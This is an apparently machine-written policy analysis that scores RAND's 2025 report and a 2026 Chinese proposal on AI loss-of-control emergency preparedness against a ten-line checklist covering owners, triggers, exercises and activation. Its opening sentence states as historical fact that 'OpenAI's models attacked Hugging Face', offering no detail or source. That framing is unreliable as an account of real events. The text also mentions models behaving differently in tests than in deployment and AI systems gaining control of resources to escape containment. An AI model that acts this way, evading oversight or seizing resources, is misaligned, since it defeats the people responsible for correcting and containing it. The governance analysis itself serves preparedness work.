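In July 2025, a year before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, RAND published one of the first proposals for handling a loss of control over AI. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) groups its recommendations under detection, escalation and containment. The marks apply to the report's key takeaways and recommendations, the part a busy official is most likely to use.

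| Item | Mark | Passage |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies covered | Partly met | One class, in which oversight "fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI" |
| Branches | Absent | Containment "may be ineffective" if a system first gains control of significant resources, but there is no other course for that case |
| Graded options | Partly met | Developers should prepare containment measures "that are rapid and flexible", with no list of steps |
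| Trigger | Partly met | Governments should establish "a set of criteria for detection", which they would still have to write |
| Review points | Absent | The closest passage, on better benchmarks, has no dates and no conditions for turning back |
| False-alarm cost | Absent | More reliable benchmarks might reduce false alarms, but no recommendation deals with their cost |
| Owner | Absent | The tasks go to groups, such as "AI developers, AISIs and relevant government departments" (AISIs are AI safety institutes) |
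| Means | Partly met | Tracking of computing resources, protected channels for employees who report dangers, and research on containment |
| Exercises | Partly met | Developers should "conduct regular training exercises", with nothing on retests |
| Activation | Partly met | Developers should have "well-defined escalation protocols", but no decision-maker or deadline is named |

The report describes problems better than it describes solutions. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should lead to an emergency response, and they warn that models may behave differently in tests than in use. They also say that containment requires advances in technical AI safety, and that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough. The mark for means is therefore slightly generous, because containment depends on methods that haven't been invented yet and so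 can't be stockpiled.

All four absent items concern what happens to a plan after it is written, when its assumptions fail, the alarm proves false or the person who cared about it leaves. These are also the problems that an author focused on the AI system is most likely to miss.

### A proposal for China

China has a general emergency law that covers prevention, early warning, response and rebuilding. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues want to fit AI into this law in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026), a revision of a November 2025 paper. They mainly recommend that regulators require every leading developer to have a frontier safety policy, which states in advance what dangerous abilities the developer will test for and what it will do if a model has them.

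| Item | Mark | Passage |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies covered | Partly met | Help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, or "something like either of these two catastrophic outcomes" |
| Branches | Partly met | Each capability threshold has its own planned safeguards, with no course for the case in which they fail |
| Graded options | Met | Filters or limits on access for moderate risks, up to "pausing deployment of models too risky for public use" |
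| Trigger | Partly met | Thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which require no harm, though regulators might let developers set their own |
| Review points | Partly met | Developers test their models "at set intervals", with no conditions for lifting a restriction |
| False-alarm cost | Absent | The high cost of pausing appears only as a reason why companies might comply superficially |
| Owner | Partly met | Developers would have to maintain a policy in order to register a model, but no person is responsible for it |
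| Means | Partly met | Channels to the authorities, vetted outside experts, and computing providers that can cut off hardware, with no tests of any of them |
| Exercises | Partly met | "Run regular tabletop exercises simulating past incidents and near-misses", with no retests |
| Activation | Partly met | Thresholds "trigger pre-planned mitigations automatically", with no rule for an emergency that no threshold anticipated |

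This proposal does better than RAND's, partly because it builds on an existing system. Developers in China must already register public models and pass a safety assessment, so a regulator could add a safety policy to the required documents.

But the marks overstate its value as a fallback plan. Zhang and colleagues compare their aim to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, and say that safety policies mainly serve the first two phases of the law. Filters and access limits work on a model that the company still controls. If the checklist counted only measures that work after an escape, the mark for graded options would drop to "partly met", because the main remaining option is for computing providers to cut off the hardware.

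The proposal also relies on companies following their policies. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, twenty companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories, had not done so by December 2025. Zhang and colleagues see this record and Anthropic's later decision to drop its promise to pause as reasons to make such policies compulsory.

Chinese regulators have at least shown they can act quickly on a small problem. When the AI agent OpenClaw spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, they restricted it at state-owned enterprises and government agencies over worries about data security. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent could misread an instruction and delete a user's emails. Telling offices to stop using a program is much easier than finding hidden copies of it, so the episode is weak evidence of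 how regulators would handle a real loss of control.

### Gaps in proposals and gaps in plans

An absent item in either table is missing from a proposal, but the government concerned may already have addressed it. China's standards committee, for example, issued guidelines in September 2025 that sort AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity and set out procedures for all four phases. They cover the response in more detail than Zhang and colleagues' proposal does.

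The proposal got several of its marks for capability thresholds, but these are not yet part of China's mandatory rules, which mostly concern harmful content and ordinary security. In a February 2024 draft, a committee did tell developers to watch for models that could copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons. Zhang and colleagues want a new standard that builds on that draft.

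RAND names no owner, but that doesn't show whether the U.S. government has assigned one. The government's own AI Action Plan is better evidence. CNAS describes it as a "high-level blueprint" that leaves open questions about how agencies will carry it out and what authority they have. These are gaps on the lines for means and activation, and an emergency could expose them. Congress could fill the activation gap by enacting one of the emergency powers that Bureau of AI reviewed.

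Britain is between the two. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced measures including changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents, according to Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026). An announcement commits a government to more than a think tank's proposal does, but it isn't enough to pass lines such as means and exercises, which require test results and a record of repairs.

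Someone who finds a gap in a proposal can fill it by adding a paragraph, and should do so before a ministry copies the text. A gap in a plan that a government already relies on needs someone responsible for fixing it, a deadline and a temporary workaround. If the plan is secret, outsiders can't tell whether it has a gap, so an auditor with access should check it against the ten lines and publish the marks without the details.

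An official adapting either proposal should start by appointing an owner. This requires one salary and a deputy's time, and without an owner nobody will review the other nine lines in four months.
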